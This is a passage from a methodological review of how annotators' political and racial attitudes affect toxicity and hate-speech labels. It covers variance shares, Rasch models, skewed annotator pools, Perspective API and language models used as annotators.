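Both 2026 analyses reuse ratings that other researchers collected years earlier. They can test whether a result holds under a better statistical model, but not whether annotators have changed since. This limitation especially matters for free-speech belief, because its link with American conservatism seems to have grown stronger since the 2000s.

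## Do annotators' attitudes outweigh differences between the texts?

In the datasets where researchers have compared the two, differences between texts explain at least twice as much of the variation in single toxicity ratings as annotators' recorded traits do. An attitude can be reliably related to the ratings and still explain little of their variation. Attitudes explain a larger share when the texts are about equally severe, or when researchers study each annotator's average over several texts. It is still unclear whether attitudes matter most on ambiguous texts, because the evidence is indirect.

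### Three sources of variation

When a group of annotators all rate the same posts, their ratings vary because some posts are worse than others, some annotators are more severe than others, and people react differently to particular posts. For example, someone may not mind swearwords but hate jokes about disability. Carelessness adds noise, which researchers can separate from these personal reactions only if people rate the same post more than once, as Martinez's participants did with tweets about immigrants. Most studies have to combine the two.

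If these sources are unrelated, their variances add up to the total variance of the ratings. In an invented example with a total of 1, differences between posts contribute 0.40, differences in annotators' severity 0.20, and personal reactions and noise 0.40.

In the 15-post study, Sap and colleagues found a correlation of −0.513 between racist-beliefs scores and offensiveness ratings of anti-Black posts. Squared, this means that racist beliefs explain 26% of the variation in people's average ratings over five posts. Everyone rated the same five, so differences between the posts can't contribute to that variation. Averaging also divides the variance from personal reactions and noise by five. With the invented figures, the variance of the averages is 0.20 + 0.40/5 = 0.28, and the attitude explains 0.263 × 0.28 = 0.074, which is only about 7% of the variance of single ratings.

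The table applies the same calculation to other outcomes. It assumes that the attitude is related only to annotators' general severity towards these posts.

| Outcome | Variance | Share the attitude explains | Size of correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ratings of all the posts | 1.00 | 7% | 0.27 |
| Single ratings of one post | 0.60 | 12% | 0.35 |
| Averages over five posts | 0.28 | 26% | 0.51 |
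| Averages over 50 posts | 0.21 | 35% | 0.60 |

The attitude has the same influence in every row, so a study that reports a correlation of 0.60 may not have found a stronger influence than one that reports 0.27.

In this example, the posts explain 40% of the variance of single ratings and the attitude explains 7%, but a different choice of posts could reverse the order. If the researchers had picked more similar posts, which contributed 0.05 instead of 0.40, the total variance would fall from 1 to 0.65. The posts would then explain about 8% and the attitude about 11%. Recruiting annotators with similar views would instead reduce the attitude's share.

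The actual ratings in the 15-post study also varied more with the type of post than with racial attitudes. People one standard deviation below and above the average racist-beliefs score differed by about 0.9 points in their ratings of anti-Black posts. Ratings of anti-Black posts differed from those of every other type by at least about two points, assuming ratings of the other types had a similar spread.

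### Severity and ambiguity

A text can affect its ratings through its severity, which changes the average, and through its ambiguity, which changes how much annotators disagree. Suppose five annotators all give one post a 2 and another a 4. The second post is more severe, and the difference between the two averages counts as variation between items. A third post gets ratings of 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5. Its average of 3 is halfway between the other two, so it adds nothing to the variation between items, and its ambiguity appears as disagreement among annotators.

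When differences between texts account for a large share of the variance in ratings, annotators broadly agree about which texts are worse. Annotators disagree more about ambiguous texts, which makes that share smaller. Evidence that texts outweigh attitudes therefore shows that the texts differ in severity, but it doesn't show how much attitudes matter when a text has several possible readings.

Most of the large text effects in earlier sections concern severity. In the German and American survey by Munzert and colleagues, for example, a post's severity affected hatefulness ratings far more than respondents' politics did. The word features that Maurer and colleagues found to predict ratings, such as hateful words, also mostly indicate a comment's severity.

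### Measured shares

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, estimated how much of the variation in ten datasets comes from annotators' recorded traits. They fitted mixed-effects models with an intercept for each text. In these models, marginal R² is the share of variation that the traits explain, and conditional R² is the share that traits and texts explain together. The share for texts is conditional R² minus marginal R².

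The table shows the five datasets closest to toxicity. Two of them, NLPositionality and SBIC, are new here. Volunteers in 87 countries annotated NLPositionality. SBIC is a collection of posts that workers in the United States and Canada labelled for social bias.

| Dataset | Annotator traits | Texts | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 571-post study | 4.5% | 56.6% | 38.9% |
| Kumar and colleagues | 10.6% | 24.3% | 65.1% |
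| POPQUORN, offensiveness | 2.9% | 29.0% | 68.1% |
| NLPositionality, toxicity | 1.7% | 41.5% | 56.8% |
| SBIC | 3.1% | 72.7% | 24.2% |

(For the 571-post study, Hu and Collier list 626 texts, so they may have used a slightly different version of the data.)

The other five datasets cover politeness, sentiment, irony and the acceptability of people's behaviour. Across all ten, traits explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation, and the texts explained at least twice as much. By contrast, demographics, attitudes and behaviour explained 72% of the variation in how Americans said they voted in the 2012 presidential election, but few posts present annotators with as clear a political choice as a vote between two parties.

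These models probably understate the influence of attitudes, because they estimate only one effect per trait across all texts. When a trait raises toxicity ratings for some kinds of post and lowers them for others, the effects partly cancel out, and the variation they cause is counted in the "Neither" column.

The trait shares don't measure politics alone either, because they combine everything in the model, including age and gender. Three of the five datasets in the table recorded only demographics. The largest share, 10.6%, comes from Kumar and colleagues' data, where religion predicted ratings much better than politics did.

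The published models also have no annotator intercepts, so any part of an annotator's severity that the recorded traits don't predict counts as "Neither". Hu and Collier tried adding intercepts and found that the estimated trait effects hardly changed, but they didn't publish how much variation the intercepts explained.

The corrected analysis by Maurer and colleagues implies that stable differences between annotators made up about 24% of the variation in POPQUORN that neither texts nor demographics explain. That variation is 68% of the total (the "Neither" column), so these differences would account for roughly 16%. With the 3% that demographics explain, annotators would account for about 19% of the total variation, texts for 29%, and personal reactions and noise for 52%. Demographics would then explain only about a sixth of the stable differences between annotators. Politics might explain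 some of the rest, but POPQUORN has no data on it.

Data from outside the United States give a similar impression. In *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* (Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues, 2026), ten annotators each labelled the same 3,000 Italian comments on immigration as racist or not. The strictest annotator labelled 1,575 comments as racist, and the most lenient labelled 379.

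Even this fourfold difference in strictness explains a limited share of the variation in labels. If five annotators had been as strict as the strictest and the other five as lenient as the most lenient, strictness would explain about 18%. The true figure is probably lower, because most of the ten fell in between. Their agreement (alpha = 0.389) implies that differences between comments explain about 39%, since alpha is close to that share for yes-or-no labels. At least 43% must therefore come from noise or from annotators picking out *different* comments as racist.

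Cucco and colleagues found that the ten annotators formed two groups that only partly agreed on which comments were more racist (the two sets of scores correlated at 0.60). Annotators disagreed mostly about politically charged language, where they differed over what was opinion and what was hate. Their political views could explain this, but the researchers identified the groups from the labels alone, and ten people are too few to link either group to an attitude.

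### Knowing the annotator or knowing their traits

Another way to judge how much traits matter is to test whether they help a model predict individual ratings. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) ran this test in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, using data from 5,002 of Kumar and colleagues' annotators. The fallacy in the title is to assume that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. Even if women rate comments as slightly more toxic than men do on average, many women will still be more lenient than the typical man.

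Their basic model learned from each annotator's past ratings. They then added components for gender, age, education or sexual orientation, one trait at a time, and compared each version with one that assigned people to groups at random. Accuracy for male annotators was 68.0 without gender information (on a scale where 100 is perfect), 67.7 with it and 67.6 with random groups. None of the differences for any trait was statistically significant.

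Traits could still affect ratings. The model had already seen at least some of each person's ratings, which show how severely that person rates more directly than gender or age could. A trait would help only if it added information about the person that their ratings didn't provide.

Predicting the ratings of *new* annotators is a fairer test. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) ran both kinds of test in *Beyond Demographics*, using five US datasets with 2,614 annotators that covered offensiveness, politeness, sentiment, intimacy and the safety of chatbot conversations. They trained a language model on the text alone, on the text plus the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or on the text plus a number identifying the annotator.

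For annotators in the training data, demographics improved predictions a little, and each annotator's ID number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID number made no substantial difference. For new annotators, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone. The small gain for familiar annotators came mostly from people whose combination of traits was unique, so the model seems to have used demographics to identify individuals instead of learning how groups such as older women rate.

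People's rating habits are therefore consistent enough for a model to learn, but these four demographic traits do very little to predict them. Neither experiment included annotators' politics or attitudes. In reviewing related work, Orlikowski and colleagues cite two results that point to a larger role for traits. The sexism study by Jiang and colleagues found that attitudes directly related to the task mattered more to a model's predictions than demographics did, though the study had only 600 training examples. In a study by Fleisig and colleagues, demographics improved predictions, while annotators' identifying numbers made them worse. The usefulness of traits may depend on the dataset and the model.

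### Estimating severity and hatefulness together

When people rate different comments, an annotator's average depends partly on which comments they happened to get. The Rasch model deals with this by estimating annotators' severity and comments' hatefulness at the same time. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, used a version that also allows for differences between the questions annotators answer:

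log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

The left side is the log-odds that an annotator chooses answer k over the answer just below it. On the right, θ is the comment's hatefulness, δ is how extreme the question is, τₖ is how hard it is to move up to answer k, and α is the annotator's threshold. A comment must be more hateful to score high for genocide than for disrespect, so the genocide question has a higher δ. Sachdeva and colleagues call α "severity", but annotators with a high α are *less* likely to give high ratings, so in everyday terms they are lenient.

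For example, if θ is 1.5, δ is 0.5 and τₖ is 0.3, an annotator with a threshold of 0.2 has log-odds of 0.5, or a 62% probability of choosing the higher of the two answers. For an annotator with a threshold of 1.2, the log-odds are −0.5 and the probability is 38%.

The model can compare annotators who rated different sets of comments only if something links them, such as comments they have in common. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus includes 70 comments with more than 200 annotations each, which Sachdeva and Boudol describe as the foundation of its measurement scale.

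In the basic model, an annotator has the same threshold for every comment. But some attitudes, such as racist beliefs, affect ratings of only some kinds of text. To model these attitudes, researchers can let the threshold depend on which group a comment attacks.

Sachdeva and colleagues did this for racial identity, using three related methods on ratings from about 10,000 annotators. After allowing for how hateful each comment was overall, they found that annotators were more likely to see elements of hate speech in comments aimed at their own racial group. They found similar patterns for other kinds of identity. The corpus also records annotators' ideology and which comments target people for their politics, so researchers could use the same methods to test whether liberals and conservatives react more strongly to attacks on their own side.

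The Rasch analysis of stereotypes by Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues took a similar approach to attitudes, with a separate estimate for each target group.

In the reanalysis by Ostrowicki and Plisiecki, a model based mostly on the meaning of the comments explained 66% of the variation in hate speech scores, but this figure may not be comparable with the text shares above. The scores came from a Rasch model and appear to have been adjusted already for annotators' severity. If so, most of the variation between annotators was removed before the analysis began.

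### Do attitudes matter most on ambiguous texts?

Annotators' attitudes could plausibly outweigh differences between the texts. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, draw on content analysis research to distinguish implied meanings that readers can work out from cues in the text, such as a marker of sarcasm, from those that require readers to use their own ideas about the world. The second kind leaves more room for attitudes to affect ratings. The study can't test whether attitudes outweigh differences between texts, because its 170 annotators rated only one hateful and one neutral post, and the researchers examined age and personality instead of politics.

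Attitudes will often appear to matter more for borderline texts, even if their influence is constant. Suppose an attitude raises the log-odds of a "toxic" label by 0.8 for every text. If 50% of annotators without the attitude would label a text toxic, 69% of those with it would do so, a gap of 19 points. For a text that 98% of those without it would label toxic, the figure for those with it is 99%, a gap of only one point, because almost everyone already agrees. To show that ambiguity makes attitudes more influential, a study would have to find a larger difference between the gaps than a constant effect would produce.

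Attitudes also matter for posts that most people judge the same way. In the 15-post study, racist beliefs were most strongly related to ratings of the anti-Black posts, which most participants agreed were offensive.

HateXplain is a dataset of 20,148 posts, each labelled by three crowd workers as hate speech, offensive or normal. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) found that the workers disagreed about 48.7% of the posts in the training set. In the test set, 42.6% of the disputed posts had only "hate speech" and "offensive" labels. The researchers take this as a sign that annotators have different thresholds for hate speech.

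The concentration of disputes between "hate speech" and "offensive" is less striking given that 33% would fall there if all disputes involved two labels and were spread evenly over the three possible pairs. Workers disagreed more often about posts labelled offensive (67.9%) than about those labelled hate speech (50.5%) or normal (35.5%). But "offensive" lies between the other two categories, so careless answers could also produce more disputes there.

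Workers also marked the words that justified their labels, which helps to show whether they disagreed because their thresholds differed or because some were careless. Among pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive, 58% marked sets of words that overlapped by more than half. The overlap was about the same among workers who agreed. Those who disagreed seem to have noticed the same words and judged them differently, though even a careless reader may mark an obvious slur.

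Despite their paper's title, Muhumuza and colleagues use a dataset, HateXplain, that has no information about its annotators' values, politics or demographics. They acknowledge that with three annotators per post they can't fully distinguish differences in annotators' thresholds from noise. Their analysis shows where annotators disagree, but not whether attitudes are the reason.

For *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) wrote 30 deliberately ambiguous posts about immigration, religion and gender. The posts could pass as ordinary opinion, but people with experience of the targeted group might read them differently. They recruited 104 people in the United States and Canada, half of whom had relevant experience, such as having migrated. Each person rated ten posts for harm on a five-point scale.

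The researchers chose ambiguous posts, and agreement was close to chance (alpha = 0.11 among people who did the task in the ordinary way). This implies that differences in severity between the posts explained only about a tenth of the variation in ratings. If background or attitudes have more influence when texts are hard to judge, this study should have shown it. But people with relevant experience, the one background trait the researchers had selected for, didn't rate the posts as significantly more or less harmful than people without it (p = 0.61), although they felt that the posts were more relevant to them.

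Munir and colleagues also randomly assigned some participants to talk to a chatbot about their experiences before rating. This group gave higher harm ratings on average (3.12 compared with 2.78) and disagreed more with one another. For the posts about gender, the average hardly changed but disagreement rose sharply, so the conversation seems to have raised some people's ratings and lowered others'. The researchers suggest that experience affects ratings mainly when people have it in mind, which a background questionnaire can't measure.

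The evidence for this idea is weak. Participants may have guessed that the researchers wanted them to see more harm. The p values for the two main outcomes, harm and personal relevance, were 0.029 and 0.041, and neither would be significant after a Holm correction for two tests. The study also had no clear-cut posts for comparison and didn't measure political attitudes, so it can't show whether those attitudes matter more on ambiguous text.

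Hu and Collier tested on which texts information about an annotator helps a language model predict that person's rating. In the data of Kumar and colleagues, it helped most for comments on which annotators often disagreed, but only slightly, as with ratings of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. It helped less when ratings ranged across the whole scale, where one might expect attitudes to matter most.

This could mean that traits produce small disagreements more than large ones, but it could also reflect how the models used the information. In a separate test on the same dataset, adding traits reduced the average error by 0.22 points but didn't improve how well the models told higher ratings from lower ones (average R² fell by 0.01). The traits may only have moved the models' predictions closer to the usual level. Orlikowski and colleagues similarly found in 2025 that annotators' ID numbers helped most on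 texts with more disagreement, which suggests that some of the disagreement is stable and personal, though their study doesn't show whether attitudes cause it.

### What a direct test would need

A direct test would use both mild and severe posts, with clear and ambiguous examples of each. People other than the annotators should judge beforehand how ambiguous each post is. If researchers define ambiguous posts as those their own annotators disagree on, a post may count as ambiguous because liberals and conservatives rate it differently, and politics will seem to matter more on ambiguous posts by definition. One solution is to measure disagreement among people with similar politics.

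Ideally every annotator would rate every post, and rate some of them twice so that researchers can estimate the noise. The researchers should measure attitudes on another day, with questions that don't resemble the posts. They could then fit a model such as this:

rating = baseline + b₁ × attitude + b₂ × severity + b₃ × ambiguity + b₄ × (attitude × ambiguity) + annotator intercept + item intercept + error

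Here b₄ shows whether the attitude has a larger effect on more ambiguous posts. The effect can look weaker near the ends of the scale because ratings there have little room to move. Modeling log-odds, as the Rasch model does, would avoid this problem. Because b₄ depends on comparing posts, even a thousand annotators can't make up for having only a few posts. With one clear and one ambiguous post, any other difference between the two could explain the result.

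Researchers could run such a test by adding equally severe but unambiguous posts to Munir and colleagues' ambiguous ones. An easier first attempt could use the 70 heavily annotated comments in Measuring Hate Speech. Researchers could estimate each comment's ambiguity from some annotators' ratings and test the effect of ideology on the other annotators' ratings, though the corpus has no measure of racial attitudes or traditionalism.

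## How the make-up of an annotator pool changes labels and classifiers

Annotators' attitudes explain only a small share of the variation in single ratings, but they can still shift a whole dataset if most of its annotators lean the same way. Combining several ratings tends to cancel out individual quirks but not a lean that most of the annotators share, so a classifier trained on the labels learns that lean as part of what "toxic" means.

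### How a skewed pool becomes a skewed label

Weerasooriya and colleagues began their study of YouTube comments with a pilot that had no political quotas. Of the 117 US workers who took part, 66% were Democrats, 23% were Republicans and 11% were Independents.

Suppose that 70% of Democrats, 35% of Republicans and 50% of Independents would flag a certain post as offensive. The probability that a randomly chosen member of the pilot pool flags it is

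0.66 × 0.70 + 0.23 × 0.35 + 0.11 × 0.50 = 0.60

In a pool with equal thirds, the probability would be 0.52. If three annotators rate the post and each flags it with probability p, a majority flags it with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³. The table extends the calculation to larger panels, assuming that researchers draw annotators at random and that the annotators answer independently.

| Annotators per post | Pilot pool flags it | Balanced pool flags it | Gap |
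|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% | 51.7% | 8.1 points |
| 3 | 64.4% | 52.5% | 11.9 points |
| 5 | 67.8% | 53.1% | 14.7 points |
| 21 | 81.9% | 56.1% | 25.8 points |
| 101 | 97.6% | 63.2% | 34.4 points |

Adding annotators widens the gap between the two pools' labels because it reduces chance variation but not the skew. The majority label increasingly reflects what most of the pool thinks, and the pilot pool has a clearer majority for flagging. The gap would close again only with panels far larger than any dataset uses, because slightly more than half of the balanced pool would also flag the post. If only 25% of Republicans would flag it, the share in favor of flagging would be 57% in the pilot pool and 48% in the balanced pool, and very large panels would give opposite labels almost every time. Averaging the ratings doesn't magnify the skew in this way, but the eight-point gap between the pools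 remains however many people take part.

The 35-point difference between the parties is invented, and it is large. If the difference were 5 points, with 55% of Democrats, 52.5% of Independents and 50% of Republicans flagging the post, a majority of three annotators would flag it 55.4% of the time in the pilot pool and 53.7% in the balanced one. Conservatives and liberals called about equal shares of the mixed comments that Kumar and colleagues collected toxic, so the political make-up of the pool may hardly matter on average for those comments. The direction of the effect can also change with the text. A mostly liberal pool would probably flag more anti-Black posts than a balanced one, and fewer posts that merely contain swearwords.

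Some evidence suggests that these differences carry over into classifiers. In *Hope vs. Hate* (Pofcher, Homan and colleagues, 2025), one Republican, one Democrat and one Independent labelled each of 3,750 YouTube comments on LGBTQ+ news as positive, negative or neutral towards LGBTQ+ people, or as irrelevant. Separate models trained on each group's labels disagreed considerably about new comments. Models trained on labels from two different groups of Democrats would also disagree to some extent, because each label came from a single person.

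Weerasooriya and colleagues compared nine offensive-language classifiers on three million comments. Eight were copies of the same language model, each trained on a different dataset. Agreement among the nine was low (Fleiss' kappa of 0.22 to 0.27, depending on the news channel), and about 17.5% of the comments would be flagged by only one of them. Training data therefore strongly affects which comments a classifier flags. But the datasets also differ in their sources and definitions, so annotators' politics can explain only part of the disagreement.

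### The Perspective API test

Sap and colleagues tested whether Perspective API's toxicity scores matched some annotators' ratings better than others'. In October 2021 they obtained scores for the posts in their 571-post study. They split the annotators into those above and below average on each attitude scale, and calculated how closely each group's ratings followed the scores.

For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators high in racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of annotators low in racist beliefs (p = 0.056). Both correlations are weak, since the scores account for about 8% of the variation in the first group's ratings and 3% in the second's. The published p value may come from a one-sided test, because a two-sided test would give about 0.10 if these posts received all 678 possible ratings.

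For AAE posts, the table shows which annotators' racism ratings followed the scores more closely.

| Closer match with the scores | Difference in correlation | p |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 0.22 | < 0.001 |
| High language purism, compared with low | 0.14 | 0.003 |
| High traditionalism, compared with low | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| White annotators, compared with Black | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Annotators' politics made no significant difference for either type of post. The researchers made 80 such comparisons, apparently without correcting for how many they made. Thirteen had p values below 0.05, and chance alone would produce only about four, so some of the differences are probably real. But the test seems to treat each annotator's many ratings as independent, which makes the p values too small.

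Sap and colleagues suggest that Perspective API underestimates the toxicity of anti-Black posts much as annotators high in racist beliefs do. Their correlation can't show that, because it measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, not how high they are. Annotators low in racist beliefs may also have given nearly all the anti-Black posts high ratings, which would leave little variation for Perspective's scores to correlate with. The researchers call the test a pilot.

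Sap and colleagues' test of Perspective API is now mostly of historical interest. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of the service. According to Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, the version that Sap and colleagues tested may have disappeared long before then. Jigsaw retrained the model without keeping old versions available, and when other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic.

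Jigsaw never documented who its annotators were, so Hartmann and colleagues call Perspective API's biases "measurable but not explicable". Nobody outside the company can tell whether the service flags AAE too often because of the annotators, their instructions or the texts they saw. The bias may also outlast the service, because some developers used it to remove toxic text from language models' training data, and this removes disproportionate amounts of AAE and LGBTQ+ content. Hartmann and colleagues have published the service's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers could repeat the comparison on any of those datasets that record annotators' attitudes.

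### Telling a model who the annotator is

A classifier that predicts each annotator's own label instead of one combined label could in principle show how the result depends on who is asked. Jiang and colleagues tried this with the labels from their British study of sexism. They gave language models a post and a description of the annotator's demographics and attitudes, which was either brief or included every survey answer, and had the models predict that person's label.

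The table shows results for models that the researchers trained further on the new labels. The scores are macro F1, which accounts for false alarms and missed cases and gives both labels equal weight. A perfect score is 100, and a model that always gives the more common label scores 36.

| Model | Post only | Brief description | All survey answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 | 63.8 | 65.8 | 64.5 |
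| LLaMA 2 | 51.9 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| LLaMA 3 | 50.3 | 43.4 | 51.7 |
| Mistral | 59.2 | 52.6 | 41.0 |

The brief description raised one model's score by two points, about as much as its scores varied between runs, and clearly lowered the scores of two others. The highest score (67.4) came from Mistral with a brief description and two example posts, but the same combination reduced LLaMA 2's score to 41.2. Jiang and colleagues conclude that well-structured brief descriptions can help and that overloaded prompts do harm, but the results support the conclusion about overloaded prompts better.

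The wording of the label mattered at least as much. Without extra training or a description, FLAN-T5 scored 60.3 when the prompt asked about "GBV" (gender-based violence) and 65.3 when it asked about "sexist" text. The annotators also barely agreed with one another, so there was little consistent behaviour for any model to learn. These results combine attitudes with demographics, and with only 43 annotators, a full set of survey answers may have been enough to identify each person. They don't show that a model could predict a new annotator's labels from their attitudes.

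### Whose ratings do language models match?

Researchers increasingly use language models in place of human annotators, so a model's political lean could affect labels in the same way as a skewed pool. Pofcher and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They found that language models without task-specific training agreed more with liberal raters than with others about the LGBTQ+ comments. The result may not hold for toxicity in general, because each comment had only three raters, all the comments concerned one group, and the question was about attitudes to that group.

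Research on what models write also finds a liberal lean. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), judges classified models' responses to the kinds of questions people actually ask. They labeled 12.8% of the original responses from OpenAI's GPT models liberal and 6.5% conservative, a difference of 6.3 points. The difference was 12.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 23.5 for Mistral Large 3. However, most of the GPT responses were neutral, and a model that sounds liberal in conversation may not rate posts as liberals do.

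A model can also imitate different annotators. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) tested models with left-wing or right-wing personas on detecting hate speech against political groups. With a left-wing persona, the small model Llama-3.1-8B flagged more posts, whatever the target. The larger Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-32B were more sensitive to attacks on the persona's own side. These two patterns resemble the general strictness and the political loyalty found among human raters. The models may have learned them from real people or from stereotypes about liberals and conservatives. Finding out which would require comparing the models' labels with those of real annotators.

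Pihulski and Kocoń (2025), in *Language, Culture, and Ideology*, gave models far-right, conservative, centrist and progressive personas and had them judge tweets about the 2020 US election. Larger models that reason step by step, such as DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, responded to the personas more consistently. This makes them easier to steer, but doesn't show which human annotators they match when given no persona. *Ideology as a Problem* (2026) proposes another way to steer a model, by adjusting its output towards an individual annotator's views without retraining the whole model.

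The choice of model can matter as much as the choice of annotators. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026), two models labelled 25,974 German TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants. GPT-5.2 labelled 21.8% as hostile and Qwen3.5 30.6%. GPT-5.2's share rose to 30.2% when it answered one general question instead of two specific ones.

Every version except GPT-5.2 with two questions flagged comments about border control and economic competition too often. This error would mainly affect people who want less immigration, so it could make a classifier politically lopsided even though nobody recruited a lopsided pool. The study didn't record its human annotators' politics, so it can't show which political side any of the models matched.

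### What each remedy corrects

Dataset creators can't correct a political skew they haven't measured. Of the 135 datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed, only three report annotators' political leanings, while 33 report age and 33 report gender. Sap and colleagues note that the creators of several hate speech datasets deliberately chose crowd workers with liberal views. They recommend that researchers publish annotators' attitude scores with the data, using short scales like the one-question versions in their own 571-post study.

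| Remedy | What it corrects | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Quotas | The share of each group among the raters | Differences within groups; the choice of groups |
| Reweighting | The influence of each group on the combined label | Groups with few or no raters |
| Publishing individual ratings | The loss of information about disagreement | The skew itself, until someone adjusts for it |
| Detailed definitions | Different readings of the question | The views of whoever wrote the definition |

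Weerasooriya and colleagues adopted party quotas after their pilot, which produced a final pool that was 35% Democrat, 35% Republican and 30% Independent. Such quotas fix the balance of parties, but not necessarily the balance of racial attitudes or traditionalism within each party. Instead of roughly equal thirds, a platform might prefer the party proportions among its users or in the general population.

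Reweighting keeps the existing ratings and counts some more than others. To give the three groups in the pilot pool equal influence, each Independent's rating would have to count six times as much as a Democrat's. The average would then depend heavily on a few people, and 100 weighted ratings would give an average about as precise as 60 unweighted ones. Reweighting also can't represent a group that has no raters on a post. If researchers drew five annotators per post at random from the pilot pool, 27% of posts would have no Republican and 56% would have no Independent.

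Publishing individual ratings lets other researchers try different weights if the data also include the annotators' traits. Hartmann and colleagues go further and propose that a toxicity score should reflect how many people agree that a post is toxic. A classifier could then report that 60% of annotators would flag a post, instead of just labeling it toxic. That is more informative, but the percentage still depends on who is in the pool. In the example above, it would have been 52% with a balanced pool. Publishing annotators' traits also puts their privacy at risk, especially when a rare combination of traits could identify someone.

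Detailed definitions address disagreement about what the question means. In a pilot, Hakimi and colleagues asked annotators one general question about hostility to immigrants, and agreement was poor (Fleiss' kappa of 0.175). They then split the task into two questions, asking whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. Agreement rose to between 0.43 and 0.49 (Krippendorff's alpha). This wasn't a controlled experiment, so the change in questions may not explain the whole increase.

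Even with the task split, annotators agreed less about the negative portrayal (0.43 to 0.49) than about the topic (0.57 to 0.59). Deciding whether a comment is hostile or merely critical of policy leaves more room for political views. Definitions can also shift the political choice from annotators to whoever writes the rules. Wang and colleagues point out that Meta and X have both changed their policies on transphobic hate speech, so annotators following different versions could give the same post different labels.

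### Should every viewpoint count equally?

Using quotas or weights assumes that annotators' differences of opinion should be fairly represented. This is harder to defend when annotators give anti-Black posts low toxicity ratings because they are prejudiced against Black people. A balanced panel would then let those annotators help decide how to protect Black people.

Sap and colleagues urge developers to shift power towards the targets of oppression. Jiang and colleagues draw on standpoint theory, which holds that only people with relevant experience can recognise subtle abuse, and argue that combining labels can erase minority voices. For example, if 90% of a targeted group and 40% of everyone else would flag a post, and the group makes up 13% of the pool, only about 47% of the pool would flag it. A large panel would usually call the post acceptable by majority vote, even though nearly everyone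 it targets objects.

The argument for counting everyone's ratings is that moderation affects everyone, and that choosing annotators by their views can determine the result in advance. The available scales are also too imprecise to identify prejudice reliably. The racist-beliefs score may partly measure conservatism, so excluding high scorers would remove many more conservatives than liberals, including some who are not hostile towards Black people. Members of targeted groups also disagree among themselves. In Chance and colleagues' study of reclaimed slurs, Black annotators disagreed strongly about which posts to report.

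Who should annotate depends largely on what the label is for. If it is meant to estimate how the public would react to a post, prejudiced people belong in the sample in proportion to their numbers, because they are part of the public. For estimating how a post affects the people it targets, those people's ratings are the most relevant evidence, and a national quota would dilute them. Researchers could publish both estimates, since a single number can't measure both reactions.

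If a label is meant to show whether a post breaks a rule, annotators' opinions of the rule shouldn't affect it, so it makes more sense to select annotators by how well they apply the rule than by their attitudes. Dataset creators could test candidates on clear examples and reject those who miss obvious attacks on Black people or flag harmless posts in AAE. Somebody has to decide the correct answers, so such a test works best with examples that liberals and conservatives judge alike.
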